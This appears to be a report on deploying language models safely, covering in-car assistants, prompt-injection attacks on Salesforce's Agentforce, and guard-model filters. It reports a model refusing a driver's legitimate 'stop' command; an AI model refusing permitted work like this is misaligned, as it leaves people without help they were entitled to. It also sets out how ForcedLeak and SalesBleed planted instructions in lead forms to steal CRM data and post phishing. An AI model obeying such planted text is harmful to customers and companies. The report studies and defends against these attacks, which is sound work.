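A deployer that cannot retrain a model will usually try better instructions first. To measure how much this helps, Afroze and colleagues gave the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, three sets of instructions. The first listed the seven possible decisions and the required output format, with no rules for choosing. The second added general advice about vehicle safety. The third supplied the detailed rules from the main test, which explain how the speaker, the vehicle's state and the available functions affect the decision.

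| Instructions | Agreement | Wrongful executions, of 161 | Valid commands refused, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions and format only | 29.2% | 3 | 37 |
| General safety advice | 28.2% | 0 | 41 |
| Detailed rules | 40.1% | 6 | 17 |

When given general safety advice, the small model produced no wrongful executions, but only because it refused every valid command. Its agreement score of 28.2% is what a program would get by refusing everything, since 57 of the 202 scenarios call for refusal.

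The detailed rules raised agreement by about 11 percentage points over the bare list, which is too large an improvement to attribute to chance. The model began carrying out some valid commands, but wrongful executions also doubled from three to six. The evidence that the rules caused this increase is much weaker. Even if the original three errors recurred, the other three would all fall under the same prompt by chance about one time in four. An increase is still plausible, because a model that acts more often has more opportunities to act wrongly.

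Detailed instructions are still worth writing. This model was too weak to apply most of them, and a carmaker would do better to start with a more capable one. Afroze and colleagues ran the hosted models only with the rules in place, so how much the rules helped is unknown.

The small model also never required confirmation, although 20 scenarios called for it. GPT-4o required it in 16 of them and each Gemini model in 19. If the product lets the model decide when a person must confirm, some requests will skip that step. It is safer for the carmaker to list the functions that need confirmation and have ordinary code ask for it every time.

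A button within the driver's reach confirms an action more reliably than a spoken "yes", which could come from a child or the radio. The prompt should name the exact action, because the driver may have asked for something else. Carmakers should also keep the list of actions that need confirmation short. A driver who has to confirm every change of temperature will soon press the button without reading, and each prompt takes attention away from the road.

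### Unlocking the doors at speed

Suppose a child in the back of a car travelling at 110 km/h says "open the doors". The speech recogniser transcribes the request, and the wrapper adds the speaker's likely role, the car's speed and the available functions. The model should refuse, but it makes one of its rare mistakes and produces a tool call to unlock all the doors.

The enforcement layer first checks that the call has the right format and names a function this assistant may use. It then reads the speed and gear from the car's own systems and ignores anything the model wrote about them. The rule for unlocking might require a speed of zero and the gear in park. The car meets neither condition, so the layer discards the call, logs it and returns a fixed message that the doors cannot unlock while the car is moving. The doors stay locked however often the child asks, because the model can operate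 them only through this layer.

The same call could succeed in a car park. If the authenticated driver made the request, the layer might unlock the doors without further confirmation. If a passenger made it, the layer would wait for the driver to press a button. In either case, it should read the speed again just before unlocking, because the car may have started moving since the request. If the speed reading is missing, the doors should stay locked. The inside handles and any automatic unlocking after a crash should work independently of the assistant, so that a strict rule does not trap anyone.

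These checks would work the same way if the instruction came from a text message that the assistant was reading aloud. Afroze and colleagues conclude that a language model should not be the final safety authority in a car, and that its decisions should pass separate checks of permissions and vehicle state before any function runs, because even the best models in their test made a few wrongful executions. Errors that are rare in one car could happen often across a fleet, and a single error involving a safety-critical function could cause serious harm.

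An enforcement layer can check only conditions that the car can measure. Cars can measure speed and gear more easily than they can identify a speaker. Afroze and colleagues gave the models perfect transcripts and correct information about who was talking, which no real car can guarantee. A rule that depends on recognising the driver's voice is therefore weaker than one that requires the car to have stopped. The layer also doesn't prevent mistaken actions that its rules permit, such as opening the glovebox when the driver asked for the charge port.

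### Safety warnings missing from answers

Drivers also ask assistants how to use the car, and an incomplete answer can be dangerous even if the assistant makes no tool call. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) describes a contest to find questions for which an assistant leaves out a relevant warning from the owner's manual. In one example, a driver asks how to switch on adaptive cruise control in bad weather. An answer that explains how to turn it on but doesn't mention that the weather can interfere with the system is unsafe.

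The contest used an open-source assistant and an industrial one from BMW. Both looked up passages in a manual and passed them to a language model to write the answer. Four competing programs and a simpler baseline each had two hours to generate questions, and another language model judged whether each answer omitted a necessary warning.

With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, BMW's assistant failed on 15% to 45% of the questions, depending on the program and the manual. With GPT-5-Chat, it failed on 20% to 38%. The competing programs were designed to cause failures, so drivers would probably see fewer. The baseline program, designed to produce natural-sounding questions about randomly chosen warnings, still found failures in 20% to 24% of its attempts. The judging model also made errors, which could have raised or lowered these figures.

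Replacing the model also made BMW's assistant less likely to omit warnings from the manual. The programs got it to omit 34% to 60% of the warnings at least once with GPT-4o-mini, and 18% to 33% with GPT-5-Chat. The same change did not clearly improve the open-source assistant. A better model may not help much if the rest of the product is poor, for example if the search through the manual does not find the warning.

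A carmaker can reduce these omissions by having ordinary code, rather than the model, supply the warnings. The manual already marks them, so the code could attach the relevant one, word for word, to any answer about a function of the car. The driver would then get the warning even if the model left it out of its summary, provided the code matched the question to the right function. Drivers might tire of hearing the same warning.

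### What the safety standards leave out

Carmakers normally justify a new system with a safety argument, which is a claim that the system is acceptably safe, supported by evidence about each hazard. Two international documents are especially relevant to language models. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a function responding too slowly, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines how far the two documents help.

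Feakins and colleagues found ISO/PAS 8800 thin on value alignment, which it defines as behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system" and covers in only a few short sections. One method it suggests, reward modelling, requires further training, so deployers usually can't use it. Another is "value specification", which for a language model amounts to writing a system prompt. The researchers consider this method unproven in safety-critical uses until someone tests it in the setting concerned. The experiment with Llama 3.2 3B is a small test of this kind, and its results were not encouraging.

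The larger difficulty is that safety engineers expect to follow a machine-learning system from data collection to final testing. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model did not choose the data or the training, and cannot inspect much of either. Feakins and colleagues therefore put more weight on choosing the right model and monitoring it while it runs, though they note that it is still unclear how such a monitor would work for driving commands.

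The researchers tested their concerns on Talk2Drive, an open-source research system that turns spoken requests into driving actions such as changing lanes, which are far more dangerous than opening a glovebox. The sample was small, with 30 commands spoken into a laptop for each of four models, and no car was moving. The researchers wanted to find out whether certain failures could happen and did not try to estimate how often.

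One obstacle was that the models responded too slowly for steering, although a driver can wait three seconds for the air conditioning. The fastest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to action, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 56 metres. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged more than three seconds. The slowest response from Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 105 seconds, during which the same car would travel more than three kilometres.

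Speech recognition caused other failures. When a researcher said "Slow down and move to the right lane", the recogniser passed Claude Opus 4.5 an empty transcript, and the model selected a lane change to the left. In another run, the recogniser transcribed an English sentence in Welsh. An enforcement layer could catch the first failure by rejecting any action that follows an empty transcript. It could also require the car's sensors to confirm that the next lane is free.

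A missing action is harder to fix, because an enforcement layer only checks the calls it receives and a refusal produces no call. When a researcher said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. The three newer models selected the stop command, so choosing one of them would have avoided this failure. For anything as urgent as stopping, though, the driver still needs a pedal that works regardless of what the model does.

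## Salesforce agents that read customer records

The main threat to an agent that works on sales records is prompt injection. Many enquiries arrive through forms on public websites, so the agent has to read text from strangers, whereas a car's assistant mostly takes commands from people inside the car.

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of customers, deals and leads (possible customers). Its Agentforce product adds agents that read those records, draft messages and take actions. A salesperson might ask an agent to summarise a new lead and suggest a reply.

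### Whose models Agentforce runs on

Salesforce's *Supported Models* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and NVIDIA. By default, an agent uses a mix that Salesforce manages, which currently includes OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another option is Anthropic's Claude, hosted on Amazon's servers. Salesforce has also added Google's Gemini models to the Atlas Reasoning Engine, the part of Agentforce that plans an agent's steps. A subscriber can choose a different model for a particular agent, or connect one from its own account with a supported provider.

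Salesforce and the subscriber are both deployers. Salesforce builds most of the wrapper, including the Einstein Trust Layer. According to Härtfelder in *Salesforce*, this layer removes personal data before text goes to an outside model, checks the responses and logs each step. The subscriber decides which records an agent can reach and which actions it can take. But the subscriber cannot repair Salesforce's code and may not hear of a flaw until Salesforce has fixed it.

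More companies will soon be in this position. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that Salesforce plans to enable Agentforce by default and then, later in its Winter '27 release, remove the setting that controls it.

### ForcedLeak, September 2025

Noma Security, a startup that sells protection for AI agents, disclosed a set of flaws called ForcedLeak on 25 September 2025. The attack used Web-to-Lead, a standard feature that puts a form on a company's website and saves each visitor's entry as a lead. Noma's researchers planted instructions in the form's free text, which had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce a routine question about that lead. The agent then followed both the planted instructions and the employee's, as Martin explains in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (2025).

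In the demonstration, the agent collected email addresses from the CRM and put them into the web address of an image. To display an image, a browser sends a request to the server named in the address, and the rest of the address goes with it. Whoever runs that server can then read the data in its logs, without the employee clicking anything. Zenity, another security company, dates this technique to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on a Bing agent.

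Salesforce had a rule that let its pages load images only from approved sites. But the registration of one approved domain had lapsed, so anyone could have bought it and received the data there. Noma said the theft would have been impossible without a way around this rule.

Noma reported the problem on 28 July. Salesforce took back the domain and, on 8 September, began enforcing a list of permitted addresses, called Trusted URLs, on everything its agents output. The change was mandatory, and administrators risked disruption if they didn't add the outside domains their agents needed, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*.

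Noma said that the agent could query too much, the form text reached it without enough cleaning, the list of approved sites was out of date, and employees' requests were easy to predict. Salesforce's statement mentioned only patches that stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, and called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". Those patches blocked one way for data to leave but did not stop a stranger's text from reaching the agent, and researchers used the same kind of form twice more in the following year.

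### From email to SalesBleed

The next flaw became public in April 2026. Researchers again planted instructions in a public lead form, but this time the agent emailed the lead data out, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). A list of permitted web addresses does not restrict email. Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required human confirmation by default for agents' email actions, according to Claw Times, which cited VentureBeat.

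On 24 September 2026, Zenity's research team published SalesBleed, an attack that also started from Web-to-Lead forms. The planted instructions told the agent to look up company names and deal sizes. Zenity said the instructions could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which typically includes "accounts, contacts, and more" (Poireault, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, 2026).

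SalesBleed got past the Trusted URLs list because the code that checked addresses parsed some unusual ones incorrectly. Agentforce could tell the employee that it had blocked the content when the request had already gone out, as Antipov describes in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (2026). The data could also leak through Slack, a workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns, because Slack automatically fetches a preview of any link in a message, and that request could carry the data out.

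The researchers also found that the agent could post phishing messages in a company's Slack discussions without asking the employee to confirm and without clearly showing who had triggered it. Colleagues would have seen a message from their own company's agent. The planted lead also stayed in the database, so the instructions could work again whenever someone asked about it.

Zenity told Salesforce about the flaws on 1 June. Poireault reports that Salesforce resolved the matter on 18 August by fixing the address check. Antipov reports that Zenity confirmed that fix on 19 August, proper labelling of Slack messages on 20 August, and all the fixes by 21 September, including mandatory confirmation before an agent posts. Antipov's timeline is more useful to subscribers because the August fix to the address check would not have stopped the phishing.

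The severity of the two disclosures is hard to compare. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that ForcedLeak scored 9.4 out of 10. SalesBleed has no number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and there is no public evidence of real misuse, according to 三村's *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (2026).

SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes a demonstration of ForcedLeak by researchers and reports no actual theft. It adds that an attack through the lapsed domain would probably have gone unnoticed, so the lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring.

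Criminals have had easier ways to get the same data than manipulating an AI agent. In June 2026, an intruder broke into Klue, a market intelligence firm, and reached the Salesforce records of several companies that had connected Klue's software to their CRM (Millward, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, 2026). That may change, since criminals are now developing tools for planting instructions where AI agents will read them, according to Underhill in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

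### Three conditions for data theft

An outsider can steal data through an agent only if the agent reads untrusted text, can access private data and can send that data out. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Zenity warns that any agent with the "same three ingredients" is at risk, whoever makes it. A deployer can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of these three conditions, without changing the model.

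Untrusted text is the hardest to remove here because the agent's job is to read enquiries. A company can still reduce it by replacing free-text fields with fixed choices, or by having a person review free text before the agent reads it. Noma also advised companies to search their existing leads for odd entries, since a planted instruction can sit in the database for months. Filters catch some of these instructions, and a design called CaMeL stops untrusted text from influencing the agent's decisions.

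Access to private data is easier to limit. Under the principle of least privilege, each agent gets only the data its task requires. In SalesBleed, the agent could search for other records that the employee was allowed to see. A salesperson needs wide access because she does many things, but an agent summarising one lead does not. The wrapper could fetch that lead and give the model no search tool. A planted instruction could then expose little more than the stranger had typed into the form.

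This makes the agent less useful. For example, it could not tell the salesperson that the lead works for an existing customer. Ordinary code could check that and show her the answer without passing it to the model.

Where an agent needs wider access, the company can mask sensitive data by replacing it with placeholders before the text reaches the model. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that Salesforce can recognise names, email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and company names by their pattern. The list omits deal sizes, so an administrator would have to mask those fields individually. If the wrapper restores the real values before it checks the reply for web addresses, it could turn a harmless placeholder in an address back into a customer's name. Masking also limits the model to 65,536 tokens of context, which could be a problem for agents that read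 long documents.

### Closing the ways out

With an allow-list such as Trusted URLs, code checks the agent's finished reply and replaces any web address that isn't on the list with a fixed label, so the browser has no outside address to contact. This works even when the model has followed the planted instructions. PromptArmor, which sells reviews of AI products, considers it a powerful defence against data theft through images and links, and against fake login pages.

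An allowlist of domains fails if an entry is wrong or the code that checks it is faulty. ForcedLeak used a listed domain that Salesforce no longer controlled, so someone has to check regularly who owns each one. SalesBleed used addresses that the code misread. PromptArmor also recommends a separate browser rule that blocks images from a listed site unless the agent needs them, so that one mistake is less likely to be enough for an attack to succeed.

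Sites where anyone can publish are a further risk, because an entry for the site covers strangers' pages as well as the company's own. *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, Salesforce's instructions for a related product, uses Google Docs as its example address. A company that keeps its files there may have to add the site, but it should know that the entry also covers other people's documents.

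Even a perfect list covers only web addresses, and an agent may have several other ways to send data out.

| Way out | Does a web address list close it? | What else can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Images and links in a reply | Yes, if the list and the code are sound | Blocking images altogether |
| Link previews in Slack | Only if the list also covers Slack messages | Posting without links or previews |
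| Email | No | A person who reads each message before it goes |
| Records or files that outsiders can open | No | Read-only access |

Email is especially hard to secure in sales because an attacker can fill in the lead form with their own address. Allowing the agent to write only to the address on the lead would not stop it from sending data to that attacker. The employee who approves the message therefore needs to check all of its text as well as the recipient, and notice anything that doesn't belong in a reply to a stranger. An employee who approves fifty replies a day may well miss it. It is safer to give an agent that writes to leads no access to other customers' data.

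Limiting data access would not have stopped the phishing in Slack, because a fake message to colleagues need not contain private data. The attack only required the agent to read untrusted text and be able to post. Requiring confirmation before the agent posts, or removing its permission to post, would address this directly.

### Choosing a model that resists injection

A deployer can also choose a model that follows planted instructions less often. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compared 22 models in 2026. It took realistic office tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks based on those PromptArmor had found in real products. The attackers' aims included stealing data and installing ransomware. Across the first 21 models, the attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases, but the success rate varied widely between models.

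| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error | On Salesforce's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 | No |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% | ±5.9 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 | No |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 | No |

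PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks, so it benefits commercially from alarming results. It also designed its attacks to work on the strongest models, and most real attackers are probably less capable. On the other hand, a model that scores zero on an easier test may not have been tested with a good attack. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, though models ranked next to each other often fall within each other's margins of error. None of the tasks reproduced Agentforce, whose wrapper would block some of the attacks and might let others through.

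Only two of the 22 models appear on Salesforce's list. In this test, a subscriber that switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Gemini 3.6 Flash would have avoided about a third of the successful attacks. The switch would have required only retesting its prompts and paying any difference in price. The test did not include GPT-4o, which is part of Salesforce's default mix, so it provides no figure for subscribers that have never changed the setting.

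Even the best result, a 2.4% attack success rate, is too high for a model to be the only defence, because an attacker can submit a form many times. If attempts were independent, 29 of them would give a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a text that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker can also change the wording.

A newer model is not necessarily safer. Grok improved greatly between versions 4.5 and 4.7, but Kimi K3.1 Pro followed planted instructions considerably more often than Kimi K3. This matters for Agentforce because Salesforce reroutes requests to a replacement when a model is retired. For example, requests for Claude Sonnet 4 now go to Sonnet 4.6. Salesforce advises subscribers to test each part of their application with the replacement before the old model is shut down, and those tests should include planted instructions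 as well as ordinary sales questions.

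## Filters that screen what goes into and out of the model

Some harmful requests and bad answers will get through even a carefully chosen model, so deployers usually add a filter next. The oldest kind is a list of forbidden words. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, recall that in 1996 residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, could not sign up for AOL because a profanity filter caught four letters inside the town's name. Word lists also miss harmful requests that contain no forbidden words.

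Guard models classify text by its meaning. Some, such as IBM's Granite Guardian, work with any language model, open-weight or proprietary, according to IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models*.

### From a written policy to an action

Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's assistant, "How do I get into my ex-husband's account to see where his sofa went?" The shop's written policy forbids helping people get into other people's accounts. The guard model, usually a small language model itself, reads the policy and the message and produces a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean a violation is more likely.

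Some guards output such a score directly. PolicyLM, which the company Musubi released in October 2026, takes a policy as input and returns a score from 0 to 1 for several categories at once. Others output a word such as "unsafe", and the deployer can use the probability of that word as the score if the software provides it.

The deployer then sets a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, ordinary code treats the customer's message as a violation, and if it is 0.9, the code lets the message through. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones, so changing it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

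When a filter flags a message, the deployer can send a fixed refusal, pass the chat to a member of staff, turn off the assistant's tools for the rest of the conversation, or just record the message. A milder response allows a lower threshold for flagging, because each false alarm does less damage.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier infers a policy's rules from thousands of examples that people have labelled. This kind of guard is fast and cheap to run, but changing the policy means training it again. With a guard that reads the policy at run time, the deployer can change a rule by editing a document, which suits a company with unusual rules and no machine-learning team.

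### Checking requests, replies and whole conversations

Blocking a request at the input saves the compute needed to generate an answer, but the filter has to predict whether that answer would be harmful. A question about how poisons work might lead to a refusal, a chemistry lesson or a recipe. An output filter checks the answer itself, so it can let the chemistry lesson through.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that public test sets differ more in which requests they label unsafe than in which replies they do. It attributes this to some test designers accepting borderline requests and relying on the model to answer them safely, while others want to block them. A deployer has to make the same choice. If it trusts its main model to refuse unsafe requests, it can filter requests leniently and replies strictly.

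Most products show or speak an answer while the model is still writing it. An output filter that checks the full answer must either delay the response or risk letting a toy say something harmful before the check finishes. One version of Qwen3Guard classifies each token as the main model produces it, so the product can stop partway through an answer, and the Qwen team reports only a modest loss of accuracy. A toymaker could also check each sentence before the toy speaks it.

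A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a gradual escalation, as probably happened with some of the chatbot toys. Several guards, including gpt-oss-safeguard and a version of Granite Guardian, can check a whole conversation instead, but this takes more computation. If the wrapper rechecks the full transcript after each of 40 exchanges, the guard processes 820 exchanges' worth of text rather than 40, unless the software saves its earlier work. Checking only the last few exchanges takes less computation but could miss a slow change of subject.

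A guard trained on chats may also do badly on the records of an agent's work, which mix messages, documents and tool calls. *HazardAuditor* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard on such records. Every record it flagged was unsafe, but it caught only 10.8% of the unsafe ones. On a different test, *BraveGuard* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard caught 15.8% of unsafe records. An ordinary Llama model caught 98.3% in that test, but largely by calling almost everything unsafe, and only 55.2% of its verdicts were correct. Both research teams were introducing competing guards, so they had a reason to stress these weaknesses, but gaps this large are hard to dismiss. For agents, an enforcement layer is a better main defence.

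### Delay and memory on a small device

Each check adds delay and uses computing power. OpenAI says that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. To limit the delay, it runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the text they flag to a slower model that reasons about the policy. Sometimes the slower check runs while the user is reading the answer, and OpenAI intervenes if necessary. This works for text on a screen, which the product can remove, but not for something a toy has said aloud.

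A product that works offline has to fit the guard model on the device alongside the main model. The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters, which take up about 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard has 21 billion. It uses only 3.6 billion of them for any one token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, but the device still has to store them all. The larger version needs an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, so it can't run inside a product such as a toy.

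A smaller guard model can be nearly as accurate as a larger one. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes how its researchers cut a Granite Guardian model from 8 billion parameters to 5 billion by removing redundant layers. The smaller model ran 1.4 times as fast with no loss of accuracy. Most current toys already send speech to a server, so their makers can run a larger guard there, though this adds expense and delay.

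### How three open guards compare

Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are open-weight models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so a deployer can run them alongside either a hosted or an open-weight model. They differ most in how they handle policy.

Qwen3Guard comes with a policy of nine categories, such as violence, sexual content, personal information and jailbreak attempts. It labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. To create the controversial label, the Qwen team trained some models to flag more text as unsafe and others to flag less, then applied the label to examples the two groups classified differently. A deployer can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Neither mode would necessarily stop a toy from telling a child where the matches are, because that answer is harmless in most other products.

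IBM explains that Granite Guardian also has built-in criteria but lets users write their own. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer always supplies the policy. A toymaker could therefore write "do not say where to find matches, knives or medicines" and test how well either guard applies it.

Developers usually report a guard's accuracy as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. F1 is high only when both are high.

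The largest Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, has a reported average F1 of 90.0 on seven English tests of requests, but that average uses the better score from its strict and loose modes on each test. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, loose mode scored 82.8 and strict mode 68.9. On the Aegis test, strict mode scored 91.4 and loose mode 76.0. A deployer has to choose a mode without knowing the right answers, and either mode used throughout averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older rival. The choice matters much less for replies, where Qwen3Guard stays ahead of its rivals in either mode.

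OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 on ToxicChat of 79.9 for the smaller model and 79.3 for the larger. In a harder internal test, OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the guard got every one right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, since a guard that was right 90% of the time on each of eight independent policies would score only 43%. Still, a deployer with many rules should test whether checking them separately works better. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

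IBM released Granite Guardian 4.1 in April 2026 as a direct replacement for version 3.3. The new version is much better at checking whether an answer followed a list of instructions, with accuracy rising from 0.458 to 0.844 on one test. But its F1 on a group of safety tests fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.79, according to figures on Ollama, a service for running open-weight models. The update might therefore help a shop that wants to enforce its own refund rules, but it might not help a toymaker whose main concern is unsafe content.

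*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) ran a version of each guard on the same 13 public datasets, which include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary text.

| Guard | Harmless text flagged | Harmful text missed | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 10% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 7% | 46% | 68% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 6% | 49% | 69% |

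All three guards missed about half of the harmful text or more. The comparison disadvantages Granite Guardian because the researchers used a small, older version. It also disadvantages all three guards because the datasets contain many attacks and several kinds of prompt injection, which a guard built mainly to recognise harmful content may not be able to detect.

False-alarm rates depend heavily on what a tester counts as harmless text. In *Exstill* (2026), a paper from the makers of a rival guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and two smaller Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless items. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, an older guard from Meta, flagged an average of 0.06% of requests in five mostly harmless datasets. Part of this difference comes from the test material and part from the guards, since the Llama Guard models tend to flag less of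 everything. A deployer therefore needs to measure the rate on its own customers' messages.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when harmful messages are rare. Suppose a product receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, far better than any guard in the table above.

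| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All messages | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The filter catches 950 harmful messages, misses 50, and raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of its 10,940 flags are correct. At 30 seconds per flag, staff would need about 91 hours to review them all.

The same filter would score very well on a typical test. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, it would catch 950 of the harmful ones and raise ten false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.97. On the million messages, its F1 is about 0.16, only because harmful messages are much rarer there. A deployer therefore cannot tell from a published F1 how many of the filter's flags will be right.

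At Qwen3Guard's error rates on the 13 datasets, the results would be much worse. The filter would catch 540 of the 1,000 harmful messages and raise about 70,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Real customers' messages are probably easier to classify than those datasets, so the true share of correct flags could be considerably higher. A filter that catches 95% of harmful messages would have to flag fewer than one harmless message in a thousand for half of its flags to be right.

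A second check can remove many false flags. Suppose the wrapper sends the 10,940 flagged messages to another guard with the same error rates. If the two guards made mistakes independently, about 903 harmful messages and 100 harmless ones would remain flagged, so 90% of the flags would be right. The second guard would also let 47 or 48 more harmful messages through. In practice, two guards tend to misclassify the same ambiguous messages, so the gain would be smaller. Two guards work best together if the first has a low threshold for flagging and the second is more accurate.

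The harm from false alarms depends on the product. If a toy bear changes the subject unnecessarily once in every hundred remarks, a child will hardly notice, so its maker can set a low threshold for flagging. A company that closes customers' accounts after a single flag needs a much higher threshold, or a person to check each case.

### Estimating when a guard is wrong

To measure its guard's error rates, a deployer would normally have people label a sample of messages. But privacy promises can prevent anyone from reading customers' messages, and a rented guard may return only "allow" or "block" without a score. In *CorrectGuard*, published in October 2026, Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft propose using a second model that reads the message and the guard's decision, then predicts whether the decision was right. The second model doesn't need access to the guard's weights or scores.

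The researchers built these predictors from 13 labelled public datasets. In each round they set one dataset aside, built the predictor from the other 12, and tested it on the one they had set aside. This imitates a difficulty deployers face, since their customers seldom write like the people who compile test sets. The most successful method gave GPT-5.4 instructions and ten labelled examples.

For Granite Guardian, simply assuming that the guard is always right was correct 58% of the time, while the best predictor was correct 84% of the time. The corresponding figures were 68% and 79% for Qwen3Guard, and 69% and 83% for gpt-oss-safeguard.

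These gains are less surprising than they look because GPT-5.4 was, in effect, classifying the messages again, and it is a much larger model than any of the three guards. When a guard's only outputs are "harmful" and "harmless", predicting that it is wrong amounts to giving the opposite answer. A deployer that can afford to send every message to GPT-5.4 could consider using it as the guard. The method makes more sense as an occasional audit or with a cheaper predictor. A fine-tuned version of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, improved on the simple assumption by 7 to 15 percentage points.

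Stricter privacy rules might forbid even another model from reading the messages. For this case, Faulkner and colleagues removed personal details, converted each message into a string of bits and added noise to make the text hard to recover. A small classifier that read only these strings did little better than assuming the guard was right, with results ranging from 0.5 points worse to 3.1 points better.

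The predictors that gave probabilities were also badly calibrated. Even in the best case, their stated confidence differed from how often they were right by an average of about 20 percentage points. A deployer therefore can't average the predictions to estimate its guard's overall error rate, which is probably the number it most wants.

The probabilities were more useful for ranking decisions from most to least reliable. With one predictor, a deployer could accept the most reliable 36% of Qwen3Guard's decisions with an error rate of 10%, or the top 60% with an error rate of 20%. It could send the rest to a stronger guard. But these figures come from datasets that contain many attacks. With Granite Guardian, the best methods brought no improvement on the only dataset of entirely harmless text, and harmless text is most of what a real product receives.

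### A proof about rewriting prompts

Filters do worse against determined attackers than against fixed tests because an attacker can keep revising a request until it gets past a filter that never changes, as Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Evolving Defense*. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Defense Trilemma* that one type of filter cannot stop every attack.

One type of filter rewrites each prompt before the model reads it, turning unsafe prompts into safe ones and leaving safe prompts unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues call this filter a "wrapper", though a deployer's full wrapper would include other parts too.

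The proof treats all possible prompts as points in a space, where similar prompts lie close together. The harm score f(x) measures how harmful the model's response to prompt x would be. A prompt is safe if its score is below a fixed threshold τ, unsafe if it is above τ, and borderline if it equals τ. The rewriting function D turns each prompt x into another prompt, D(x).

A deployer might want D to have three properties:

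- It is continuous, so that very similar prompts have very similar rewrites.
- It preserves usefulness, which here means that D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- It is complete, which means that f(D(x)) is below τ for every prompt.

By the theorem, no D can have all three if the harm score is also continuous, both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and the space is connected, meaning all in one piece. The five-step proof also needs a mild technical condition, which ensures that a sequence of prompts cannot approach two different prompts at once.

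1. Consider the prompts that D leaves unchanged. If a sequence of them approaches some prompt x, their rewrites approach D(x), because D is continuous. But each rewrite is the same as the original, so the rewrites also approach x. Therefore D(x) = x, and the set of unchanged prompts contains all of its limits.
2. D leaves every safe prompt unchanged. By the first step, it must also leave unchanged any prompt that safe prompts can approach.
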